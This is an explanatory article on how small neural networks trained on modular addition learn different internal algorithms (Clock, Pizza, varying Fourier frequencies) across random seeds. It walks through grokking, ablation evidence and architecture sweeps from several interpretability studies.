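# Different algorithms found across random seeds on small algorithmic tasks

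## The task, the seed and three ways trained networks can differ

A neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start at random values. Two networks with the same design, training examples and settings but different random seeds start with different weights and may end with different ones. Researchers have studied these differences mainly on very small problems with exact answers, especially modular addition, which is computing the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. On this task, changing only the random seed can produce a network that computes the same answers by a different internal method, or one that never learns to add.

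### Modular addition as a table with blanks

Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, the fixed number is 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, the remainder when 13 is divided by 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the task with this example. Most studies replace 12 with a prime number p. If p = 5, adding 3 and 4 gives 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

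Since a and b each take one of p values, there are p² possible pairs, and the whole problem fits into a square table. Here is the one for p = 5, with eight of its 25 answers left out:

| a + b mod 5 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **a = 1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 |
| **a = 2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **a = 3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | 2 |
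| **a = 4** | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 | ? |

A researcher trains the network on the seventeen filled cells and then tests it on the eight blank ones, called the held-out pairs. The filled share of the table, here 68%, is called the coverage. Real experiments use larger tables and often fill a smaller share of them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained on 30% of them. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses p = 97 and trains on 20% of the pairs, which gives 1,882 for training and 7,527 for testing.

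The network receives 7 as one of p arbitrary tokens, without size or digits, so it has to learn any structure from the filled cells. It can fill in the blanks only because this table has a pattern. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, counts p to the power p² tables of this shape, and the overwhelming majority are random fillings that no learning method could complete.

### Grokking

Interest in these tables grew out of work at OpenAI by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who in *Grokking* trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on tables for addition, division and a range of other operations. An earlier version (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2021) appeared at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half of the table for training, the network fitted its training pairs almost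 perfectly in under a thousand steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly all the held-out pairs right, a late jump they named grokking.

The time to generalization depended heavily on how much of the table the network trained on. For a table of permutations, when the training data covered 25 to 30% of the cells, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time by 40 to 50%. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized, even with 95% of the table to train on, at least within the number of steps that Power and colleagues allowed.

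They also found that weight decay helped more than most other changes to training. Weight decay steadily shrinks every weight towards zero, so a weight stays large only if training on the examples keeps increasing it. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, each weight loses a thousandth of its value at every step. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked addition without weight decay or another form of regularization. However, Gromov obtained grokking with plain gradient descent and no regularization, using a simpler network and a different measure of error, and the famous division run had no weight decay either. Weight decay therefore strongly affects whether and when a given setup generalizes, but grokking can occur without it.

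A task of this kind has unusual advantages for studying what networks learn in training. A researcher can check a network on every possible input, which is impossible for a language model. Each run takes little compute, so researchers can repeat it many times. The mathematics of the task is also understood well enough that Gromov could write a formula for weights that solve it and compare them with the trained ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, call the task canonical for this approach. However, few real problems look like it, and a result about a 113 by 113 table may not carry over to anything else.

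### Embeddings, logits and frequencies

A typical network for modular addition first converts each input number into a vector of learned entries, called its embedding. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, each embedding has 128 entries. Later layers combine the embeddings of a and b, and the last layer produces p scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer. The prediction is the candidate with the highest logit. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so two networks can give the same answers even if their other logits are quite different.

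In trained networks the embeddings often lie on circles. The simplest circle places the numbers 0 to 4 in their usual order, each 72 degrees after the last. Another places each number 144 degrees after the last, so the order around the circle is 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. In both arrangements, adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum modulo 5. In the second, for example, 3 is at 72 degrees and 4 is at 216. These angles add up to 288 degrees, which is the position of 2, and 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5.

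The frequency k is the number of full turns around a circle that the sequence 0, 1, 2, …, p − 1 makes before it returns to its start. The number a has the coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). Frequencies k and p − k differ only in the direction of travel, so there are two distinct frequencies for p = 5 and 56 for p = 113.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly when p is large. At p = 113 and k = 14, a step of 8 is 112/113 of a turn, so numbers 8 apart almost coincide on the circle. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.998, compared with 1 for a perfect match. Frequency 35 puts the same two numbers on nearly opposite sides of its circle. A network that adds up the evidence from several circles can therefore distinguish answers that lie close together on one of them. Nanda and colleagues give this as the reason their networks use a handful of frequencies at once.

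When p is prime, the full table does not favor any one frequency over another. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero m keeps the table correct, because ma + mb = m(a + b), but changes frequency k into frequency km. Some combinations of frequencies do separate the answers better than others. But if one network ends up with frequency 14 where another has 17, something other than the rule of addition must explain the difference, and the obvious candidates are the random choices made at the start.

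### What a seed fixes

A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. In a training run, that sequence sets the initial weights. It may also select which cells of the table are used for training and, if training uses small batches, determine the order of the examples.

"Different seeds" therefore means different things in different papers. Power and colleagues drew a new random split for each run and trained in batches of up to 512 examples, so all three sources of chance varied. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses the same procedure, training on a random half of the mod 97 table. Nanda and colleagues computed every step from the whole training set, so batch order could not vary. When checking what their networks compute, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (*Grokking Can Be Steered*, 2026)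 gave all seeds the same split as well, so only the initial weights differed. He and colleagues mostly trained on the complete table, so there was no split to vary.

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) does the reverse. Every run starts from the same pretrained language model of 11,856 parameters, and the seed determines the training examples and their order. The initial weights therefore cannot explain why one run fails and another succeeds. If each run had both a new split and new initial weights, one could not tell whether a failure came from the weights or from the set of training cells.

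The seed does not fully determine a training run's result. Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the machine adds numbers and therefore the rounding. Some runs then switched between success and failure, even though their seeds were unchanged.

### Frequencies, procedures and failures to generalize

The mildest difference between seeds is in which frequencies the network uses. The main network of Nanda and colleagues relies on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, while another seed in the same setup gave a network that uses only 40, 44 and 53. Both add by rotation around circles, and their losses on held-out pairs are almost equal, at around two ten-millionths. The set of frequencies cannot differ between networks that use every available one. A network with 512 hidden neurons that He and colleagues trained at p = 23, where only 11 frequencies exist,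 used all 11. In such networks, the initial weights still determine which neuron carries which frequency.

Networks may also differ in how they combine the frequencies. Zhong and colleagues describe two procedures, Clock, which adds the angles of the two inputs, and Pizza, which averages their embeddings and uses the direction of the average. They report that networks trained on the same data can learn different procedures after small changes to settings and initial weights. But much of their evidence comes from sweeps that changed the architecture along with the seed, so it is hard to tell how much the seed alone matters. Sager and colleagues kept the architecture constant and varied the training method. For every method that generalized, their tests pointed to Clock and against Pizza in every seed.

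Networks that follow the same procedure can still differ. Sager and colleagues distinguish the algorithm, which is the computation a network performs, from the circuit, which is how that computation is divided among its neurons. Their standard networks got about 99.8% of held-out pairs right, yet the logits of different seeds correlated at only 0.446 (1 would mean the scores rise and fall in perfect step). Different frequencies would produce this gap, since each frequency produces its own pattern of second-best scores, but the correlation alone does not establish the cause. The number of neurons involved in the computation hardly depended on the seed. It was about 154 of 256 under the standard method and 254 under a modified one.

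A network may also never learn the general rule. Ootani reports a grok-rate, the share of seeds that reach 70% accuracy on held-out examples within the training budget. On the harder task of computing ab + cd modulo 10, four of ten seeds reached that threshold when trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs, and all ten did with 3,000. The seed affects whether a network succeeds mainly when the amount of training data is between too little and plenty. A study outside this range can easily find that every seed succeeds, as all five did in the main setup of Nanda and colleagues.

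Only a failure to generalize substantially changes a network's answers. The table contains every possible input, so two networks that fill it correctly always give the same answers, even if their frequencies and procedures differ. Their logits differ, and so do their margins, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one. This can matter when someone damages or edits the network, but it doesn't affect the intact network's predictions. (In practice accuracy is sometimes 99.95% rather than 100%, which means a few wrong cells in a table of this size.) A network that has only memorized the training pairs agrees with the others on those pairs but gets most of the rest wrong.

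Training examples directly constrain behaviour only on the inputs they contain, and in modular addition chance determines much of what they leave open, including the mechanism. In more capable systems, chance might also determine goals, meaning what a system's behaviour consistently brings about across situations, including ones that did not occur in training. Two runs with equally good test results might then produce systems that pursue different things once circumstances change. Whether this happens depends partly on whether a difference in goals would resemble a difference in frequencies, in procedure, or in what the network does with inputs it was not trained on.

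## Single networks taken apart: addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail how one trained network adds modulo 113. The network is a one-layer transformer that takes the sequence "a b =" as input. An attention layer carries information about a and b to the position of the equals sign. The signal then passes through 512 neurons, each of which replaces negative values with zero, and a final matrix turns the neurons' outputs into 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues called the procedure they found in these weights Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it Clock.

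### Adding angles by multiplying waves

On a circle of frequency k, each unit covers an angle of w = 2πk/p. The number a therefore sits at angle wa and b at angle wb, and the network needs the angle w(a + b). It gets there in four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), for each of a few frequencies.
2. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these values together to get the coordinates of the summed angle: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
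3. For every candidate answer c, the final matrix computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The same matrix adds these cosines over all the frequencies, and the total is the logit of c.

The network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder, because subtracting p from a + b changes the angle by a whole number of full turns, which leaves its cosine and sine the same. The third step is also easy, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the matrix can store.

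The second step is the difficult one because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which a layer that only adds up its inputs with fixed weights can't do. Attention can do it approximately. Each attention head takes a weighted average of the information at the positions of a and b, using weights calculated from a and b themselves, so its output includes products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). In the main network, two of the four heads produced such products, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two had almost exactly opposite weights, so their products cancelled, and together they amplified the waves at all five frequencies. The neurons apparently produce the remaining products, at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

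### An example with p = 7

If a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, or 2 modulo 7. With k = 1, each unit covers 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The cosines of these angles are −0.223 and −0.901, and the sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2.

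With k = 3 the numbers sit elsewhere. Now 5 is at 51.4 degrees and 4 is at 257.1, which add up to 308.6, and on this circle that is again the position of 2. The logits for all seven candidates are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 only | k = 3 only | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | 0.623 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.901 | −0.277 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.623 | −0.901 | −0.277 |
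| 4 | −0.223 | 0.623 | 0.401 |
| 5 | −0.901 | −0.223 | −1.123 |
| 6 | −0.901 | −0.223 | −1.123 |

A network with only frequency 1 and a network with only frequency 3 both output 2. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 3 in the first network and 0 and 4 in the second. The logits depend only on a + b − c, so for any other pair of inputs, each network produces the same seven scores in shifted positions. The two networks therefore have the same output in all 49 cells of the table.

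Adding the two frequencies widens the margin, because the candidates that score well on one circle score badly on the other. The right answer leads by 0.377 with either frequency alone and by 1.599 with both. (Adding the third and last frequency, k = 2, would give every wrong answer −0.5 and the right one 3.)

At p = 113, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998 on any single circle, compared with 1 for the right answer. A network with one frequency would have to multiply its cosine by about 6,500 to put the right answer 10 points ahead of every other candidate. With the main network's five frequencies, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one 2.59, so a factor of about 4 is enough. Weight decay therefore penalizes the five-frequency solution much less.

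### Evidence from one network

Nanda and colleagues first noticed periodicity. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves, and a Fourier transform gives the size of each wave. A list without structure would have some weight at all 56 frequencies. In the trained embedding, only six frequencies had non-negligible weight, and only five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered in later layers. The logits, taken as a function of both inputs, had 20 sizeable components out of 12,769, and all 20 were products of waves at those five frequencies. This suggests that the network works with rotations, but many calculations could use the same waves.

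Nanda and colleagues next tested whether the weights follow the identities. To within 0.55% of its size, the matrix that turns neuron outputs into logits responds to only ten patterns across the neurons, out of the many it could respond to. These are a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. They then measured what the neurons contribute to each pattern. For the cosine at frequency 14, the contribution was 44.6 times cos(wa)cos(wb) minus 43.6 times sin(wa)sin(wb). The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they nearly are. For each of the ten patterns, a single term of the form cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

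They also fitted the logits with a sum of five cosines of w(a + b − c), which explained 95% of the variation. The remaining 5% doesn't seem to help the network. When they replaced the real logits with the fitted ones, the loss (a measure of error that falls as the network gives the right answer more probability) on held-out pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Fits of this kind show that a formula resembles what the network does. To test whether the network depends on that formula, Nanda and colleagues used ablation, which means deleting part of a network's computation and measuring the damage. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which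 is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers.

The evidence is somewhat weaker for individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula with waves of a single frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variation, and replacing the neurons with these formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 fit less well. It is well established that the neurons' output contains the coordinates of the summed angle, but it is less clear how each neuron contributes to the multiplication. The later dispute over whether Clock correctly describes such networks is partly about the multiplication.

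Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, ran the same network's published weights on all 12,769 pairs and found every answer correct. They then tested its behavior between numbers by feeding it points that correspond to no number. An exact multiplier would turn a tiny circle of input changes into another circle. For each key frequency, this network typically turned it into an ellipse about twice as long as it was wide, and in some regions it reversed the direction of travel. The network therefore adds angles accurately at the 113 positions it trained on but is not an exact multiplier elsewhere. Fuentes and colleagues point out that this is compatible with the earlier analysis, which made no claim about such inputs.

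### Following the procedure through training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they used two measures to check how much of the rotation procedure the network had learned at earlier stages of the same run. The restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the logits, so it is low if rotation alone gives good answers. The excluded loss removes the key frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs. It is low if the network can still answer from memory, because a memorized table should be spread over many frequencies and removing five should barely affect it.

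In the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training pairs), the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorizing and not yet using the key frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to about 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network increasingly relied on rotation, even for pairs it had memorized, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorized table. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, so the rotation procedure apparently did not form.

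Fuentes and colleagues found much the same timing with a different measure. The five frequencies explained 2.8% of the variation in the logits at epoch 2,400 and 96.9% at epoch 40,000, and most of the increase came between epochs 5,400 and 11,400.

Test accuracy is a poor guide to when a network's procedure forms, because much of it forms before accuracy rises. The two measures from Nanda and colleagues are better guides, but using them requires first finding the trained network's key frequencies, which differ from seed to seed.

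### Four more seeds

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks in the same setup with different seeds and repeated the main tests on each. The last two columns of the table give the test loss after the team deleted either the key frequencies or everything else.

| Seed | Key frequencies | Test loss | Key frequencies deleted | All others deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 0.57 × 10⁻⁷ |
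| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.10 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 0.62 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 0.60 × 10⁻⁷ |

The other four networks passed the same tests as the first. The trigonometric terms explained between 93% and 99% of the variation in the components of the neuron activations that the final matrix uses. Each network did worse than random guessing when its key frequencies were removed, and better than before when only those frequencies were kept. All five runs finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400.

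The five networks differed in when they generalized and in their frequencies. No two share more than one frequency, and there are only three overlaps in total (31, 42 and 52). If each network had drawn its frequencies at random from the 56 available, we would expect 2.8 overlaps. Five networks are far too few to show that all frequencies are equally likely, but these results don't suggest that any frequency is favored. A theory of training would have to explain what decides the outcome of a particular run.

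The number of frequencies also varied, from three to five, as did their relative strength. In seed 2, the signal that the final matrix reads at frequency 44 is more than three times as strong as the one at frequency 40. In the main network, the strongest signal is about one and a half times as strong as the weakest.

These results show that ordinary training can produce the rotation procedure, and that it did so five times with different frequencies. They are weaker evidence of how often it happens, because even if only 55% of seeds led to rotation, five in a row would still come up about one time in twenty. Nanda and colleagues mention that their case study took a large amount of manual effort, so it would be hard to repeat for hundreds of seeds. Their tests for the later networks were also designed around the first one, and a network that combined the same waves in another way, as in the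 Pizza procedure, might pass several of them.

They extended the check to 27 networks trained under other conditions, with more training data, two layers, other primes, or dropout (which randomly switches off neurons during training) in place of weight decay. All 21 that they trained with weight decay used some variation of the same algorithm. If "some variation" counts as the same procedure, these 21 and the original five make it unlikely that the true share of small transformers of this type using it is much below 90%. The fit was noticeably worse in some of the 27 networks. One network trained on 80% of the table used just two frequencies, and the sum of cosines explained 64% of the variation in its logits. Three networks with light dropout used eight or nine frequencies, and the sum explained between 71% and 74% of the variation.

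Two of the five runs at p = 109 share three frequencies (8, 32 and 41). If each network's set of frequencies were random, such an overlap would occur in only about one in a hundred groups of five runs. It may well be a coincidence, since a search through enough tables will turn up something similar, but it could also mean that some combinations are more likely than others.

### Retrained networks in 2026

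Fuentes and colleagues trained six more networks with the original design and settings, changing the seed. They do not say whether the seed also changed which pairs went into the training set. For each network they list the five frequencies with the largest waves in the embedding:

| Seed | Five largest frequencies in the embedding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6, 23, 35, 39 |
| 2 | 6, 7, 15, 27, 38 |
| 3 | 9, 18, 27, 53, 55 |
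| 4 | 11, 25, 32, 40, 49 |
| 5 | 9, 34, 37, 38, 55 |
| 6 | 7, 11, 35, 41, 43 |

The six lists contain 22 different frequencies, and none appears more than twice. There are eight overlaps, again close to the 6.7 expected from random drawing. All six networks got at least 99.4% of the full table right.

However, a network may not use every large wave in its embedding. The sixth frequency in the original network's embedding, 31, contributed very little to its logits. Fuentes and colleagues always took the top five, so they may have included some frequencies like this, and they did no ablations on the new networks that would identify them.

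They scored each frequency for distortion, where 0 means exact multiplication and a random map typically scores 1. The five key frequencies of the original network scored between 0.30 and 0.45, and frequency 31 scored 1.22. Of the thirty frequencies in the new networks, 22 scored between 0.30 and 0.45, but four scored above 0.90 (3 and 35 in seed 1, 18 in seed 3, and 43 in seed 6). If those four are also idle, these three networks would use three or four frequencies each, like the four extra seeds of 2023. This is a guess, and the score was not designed to show whether a frequency is idle. Two of the six networks came from outside contributors without their saved weights, so the team could not recheck those measurements.

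Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, saw frequencies change with the seed in a simpler kind of network with no attention layer. It adds the embeddings of the two inputs, passes the sum through one layer of neurons and reads off the answer. Its initial weights are much smaller than usual. The task, a + b + 1 modulo N, is also slightly different, and N is 40 in the companion experiments. In one of those networks, the embeddings formed a ring on which each number's neighbor was 19 further on, so 1 was followed by 20 and then by 39. This ring corresponds to frequency 19, where adding 1 moves a number 19/40 of a turn, so adding 19 moves it nine full turns plus 1/40 of a turn, to the next position on the ring.

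Yao and colleagues then trained ten networks that differed only in the seed. For each network, they calculated how similar every pair of embeddings was and looked for the frequency that best reproduced these similarities. The best match varied from seed to seed. But they searched only frequencies above 10 and kept one per network, so the result describes the dominant shape of the embedding and doesn't show which other waves the network may use. Like Fuentes and colleagues, they did not test whether the answers depend on the frequency they identified by deleting any part of the network.

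Yao and colleagues trained all ten networks on the complete table, which left no held-out pairs for testing. Differences in the training examples therefore cannot explain why the frequencies vary between these networks, though they might for the six retrained transformers. The variation must come from the initial weights or from the order of the examples, if that order was random.

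## Varying the architecture: the Clock and Pizza procedures

The rotation procedure multiplies waves in a by waves in b, and in the networks of Nanda and colleagues, attention did part of this multiplication. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer whose attention can't multiply, because they replaced the attention weights with constants so that the layer only adds the embeddings of a and b. The network still learned to add modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues concluded that it uses Pizza instead of Clock, and they then looked for the conditions under which training produces each one.

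### Averaging instead of multiplying

Pizza begins with the same circles as Clock, but the network then takes the average of the points for a and b. With w = 2πk/p as before, this average is, by a standard identity,

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This point is |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| from the center of the circle. Its direction is half the summed angle, or exactly opposite if the cosine is negative.

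On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 2 and 3, 1 and 4, and 12 and 5 add up to 5, as do 10 and 7 on the opposite side. The averages of these pairs all lie on one diameter. Pairs that add up to 6 have their averages on a diameter 15 degrees further round. The points closer to one of these diameters than to any other form two opposite slices, like those of a pizza, and the network has to determine which pair of slices contains the average.

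The network must double the half angle to get the full angle. Doubling also removes the ambiguity about direction, because two opposite directions are half a turn apart, and doubling turns that into a full turn. Exact doubling would again require multiplication, since cos(2t) = cos²(t) − sin²(t), but |cos(t)| − |sin(t)| is within 0.17 of cos(2t) for every angle t. A network whose neurons replace negative values with zero can easily compute |x| by adding the outputs of two neurons, one that passes on x when x is positive and one that passes on −x when x is negative.

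If (x, y) is the average of the two embeddings, the rest of the procedure is:

1. |x| − |y| is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b)).
2. (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 is the same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees, and is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × sin(w(a + b)).
3. The final matrix scores every candidate answer c as in Clock, so the logit is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

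The Clock logit is cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Pizza logit differs only by the extra factor at the front. For a given pair of inputs, this factor is the same for all candidates, so it doesn't change which one has the highest logit on that circle. But it shrinks the margins between candidates, most of all when a and b are nearly opposite each other.

For 4 + 1 with p = 7 and k = 1, the average of the two embeddings is (−0.139, 0.174), which is only 0.22 from the center, at an angle of 128.6 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 257.1 degrees, the position of 5. The two absolute-value formulas give (−0.035, −0.196), at an angle of 259.8 degrees, which is less than three degrees off. The answer is still right, but its logit is only 0.084 higher than that of the best wrong answer, compared with 0.377 under Clock.

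The table gives the extra factor for every possible difference between the inputs at p = 7:

| Difference between a and b | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 or 5 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The numbers 4 and 1 differ by 3, which puts them 154 degrees apart at frequency 1 and 51 degrees apart at frequency 2. The factor is therefore 0.22 at frequency 1 and 0.90 at frequency 2. A network with both frequencies has a lead of 0.762 on this pair.

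When p is even, some pairs are exactly opposite. On the 12-hour face, 1 and 7 average to the center, and so do 2 and 8. The first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10, but the sums cannot be computed from the average because it is the same for both pairs. A prime p has no exact opposites, but at p = 59 the factor still falls as low as 0.027. Pizza therefore needs several frequencies even more than Clock does.

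Zhong and colleagues prove that any function that sums waves in a and b at one frequency w, and treats the two inputs alike, equals cos(w(a − b)/2) times a term that depends only on a + b. The extra factor therefore doesn't depend on the absolute-value trick, so they define Pizza by the factor in the logits rather than by a specific arrangement of neurons.

### Two networks that add modulo 59

The evidence for Pizza comes mainly from comparing two one-layer transformers. Model A has constant attention and Model B has ordinary, learned attention. Both trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs.

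| | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (learned attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |
| Procedure, according to Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether the network treats its two inputs alike. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding gives how much the logit would rise if each entry of the embedding increased slightly. For inputs a and b and a candidate c, the logit of c has one gradient with respect to the embedding of a and another with respect to the embedding of b. The score is the cosine of the angle between these gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, a small change to either one has the same effect, so the score is 100%. In an exact Clock,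 the cosine for a single frequency is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

Model A's score is therefore close to what its design guarantees, whatever the network does with the sum. It can fall slightly short of 100% because the embedding of b also reaches the neurons by a direct route that bypasses attention. Model A's score rules out Clock but is not evidence for Pizza in particular. Model B's score is far from 100% but well above zero, so Model B is not an exact Clock by this measure.

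The distance irrelevance metric tests for Pizza's extra factor. It uses only the logit of the right answer, for which cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1, so in a Pizza network only the extra factor remains. For each possible difference between a and b, Zhong and colleagues computed the standard deviation of this logit over the 59 pairs with that difference. They then averaged these standard deviations and divided by the standard deviation over all 3,481 pairs. A score near 0 means the difference between the inputs almost fully determines the logit, as in Pizza, while a score near 1 means the difference hardly matters.

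This score would be undefined for an exact Clock, because every right answer would have the same logit and both standard deviations would be zero. Model B's score of 0.85 therefore describes how its imperfections are distributed. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model B to a single circle, the right answer's logit unexpectedly varied with a + b. They conjecture that the network adds the angles almost exactly and that the variation arises in the final step, where it scores the candidates.

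The best evidence that Model A uses Pizza also comes from reducing the embeddings to single circles. Each circle takes up two principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Zhong and colleagues kept only one such pair of components and ran the network again. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of all input pairs (a, b) right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the extra factor predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

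They then compared all the logits of the reduced Model A, 59 for each of the 3,481 pairs, with both formulas:

| Frequency of the circle | Variation explained by the Clock formula | Variation explained by the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 44 (equivalent to 15) | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The Clock and Pizza formulas share a wave, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variation even in an exact Pizza. Its 75% for Model A therefore doesn't mean that the model is partly a Clock.

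### Extra circles and the work of the neurons

Model A's embedding has three more circles, at twice the frequencies of the main ones. Numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle are close together on the circle with twice its frequency. The average on this second circle is cos(w(a − b)) × (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))), where w is still the angle for the main circle. This already contains the full summed angle, so no doubling is necessary. The network reverses the sign, which makes the contribution positive for nearly opposite inputs, where the main circle is weakest. Zhong and colleagues call these circles accompanying pizzas. When they isolated each one, a formula based on this idea explained more than 97% of the variation in the logits.

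The extra circles contribute little to the finished network's accuracy. Model A still got 99.7% of pairs right without them, and only 16.7% with them alone. They were somewhat more useful earlier in training. In a constant-attention network after 600 epochs, removing one such circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the network forms these circles early to compensate for weaknesses in the main ones, and that weight decay later makes them mostly redundant.

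The evidence on how the neurons double the angle is less direct. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Zhong and colleagues established the doubling by running the neuron layer on every possible input, which shows what the layer outputs but not how it computes it. Zhong and colleagues did examine the weights of one Pizza network in detail, but that network was simpler and had no attention. For one of its circles, 44 neurons each respond to the averaged point from a different direction. Their weighted sum is close to 8cos(2t + 2), where t is the direction of the average. This is the required wave at double the angle, shifted and rescaled. The network therefore spreads the doubling over many neurons, whereas the textbook version of Pizza would need only eight.

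### Moving gradually from one design to the other

Models A and B differ only in their attention, and Zhong and colleagues interpolated between them using a parameter α, the attention rate. The network uses α times its learned attention weights plus (1 − α) times a constant, so it has the design of Model A at α = 0 and that of Model B at α = 1.

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports three sweeps. In the first, one-layer transformers had a width of 128 (the number of entries in each embedding), and each run drew its attention rate at random between 0 and 1. In the second, each run also drew its width at random, between 32 and 512. The third used transformers with two, three or four layers. Most runs reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, and the rest were discarded. The main plots include only networks with circular embeddings.

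Most of these networks had either low gradient symmetricity, which *The Clock and the Pizza* interprets as Clock, or low distance irrelevance, which it interprets as Pizza. When the two scores conflict, the paper uses distance irrelevance to decide whether a network counts as Pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock. The distance irrelevance threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The preprint sets it at 0.5 and the conference version at 0.4, while the calculation of the boundary between the two regions uses 0.6.

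At low attention rates the networks were mostly Pizza, and at high ones mostly Clock. The attention rate separating the two clearly rose with the width, and Zhong and colleagues describe the boundary as almost linear. They drew it by logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an outcome changes with the settings. This method produces a straight boundary unless one adds curved terms, so the drawn line is weak evidence that the true boundary is straight.

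Their explanation is that the two parts of the network compete. A wider network has more capable neuron layers, but each attention weight is still a single number, so attention gains less from the extra width. This would favor Pizza in wide networks, even with fully learned attention. They tested this at a width of 1,024 and an attention rate of 1. After "several tries", they obtained a circular network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which is a Pizza by both measures. So ordinary attention, which lets a network multiply, doesn't force it to use Clock.

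The results held up when Zhong and colleagues used a smoother type of neuron, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input. The equals sign makes these networks easier to compare with those of Nanda and colleagues, which also received one.

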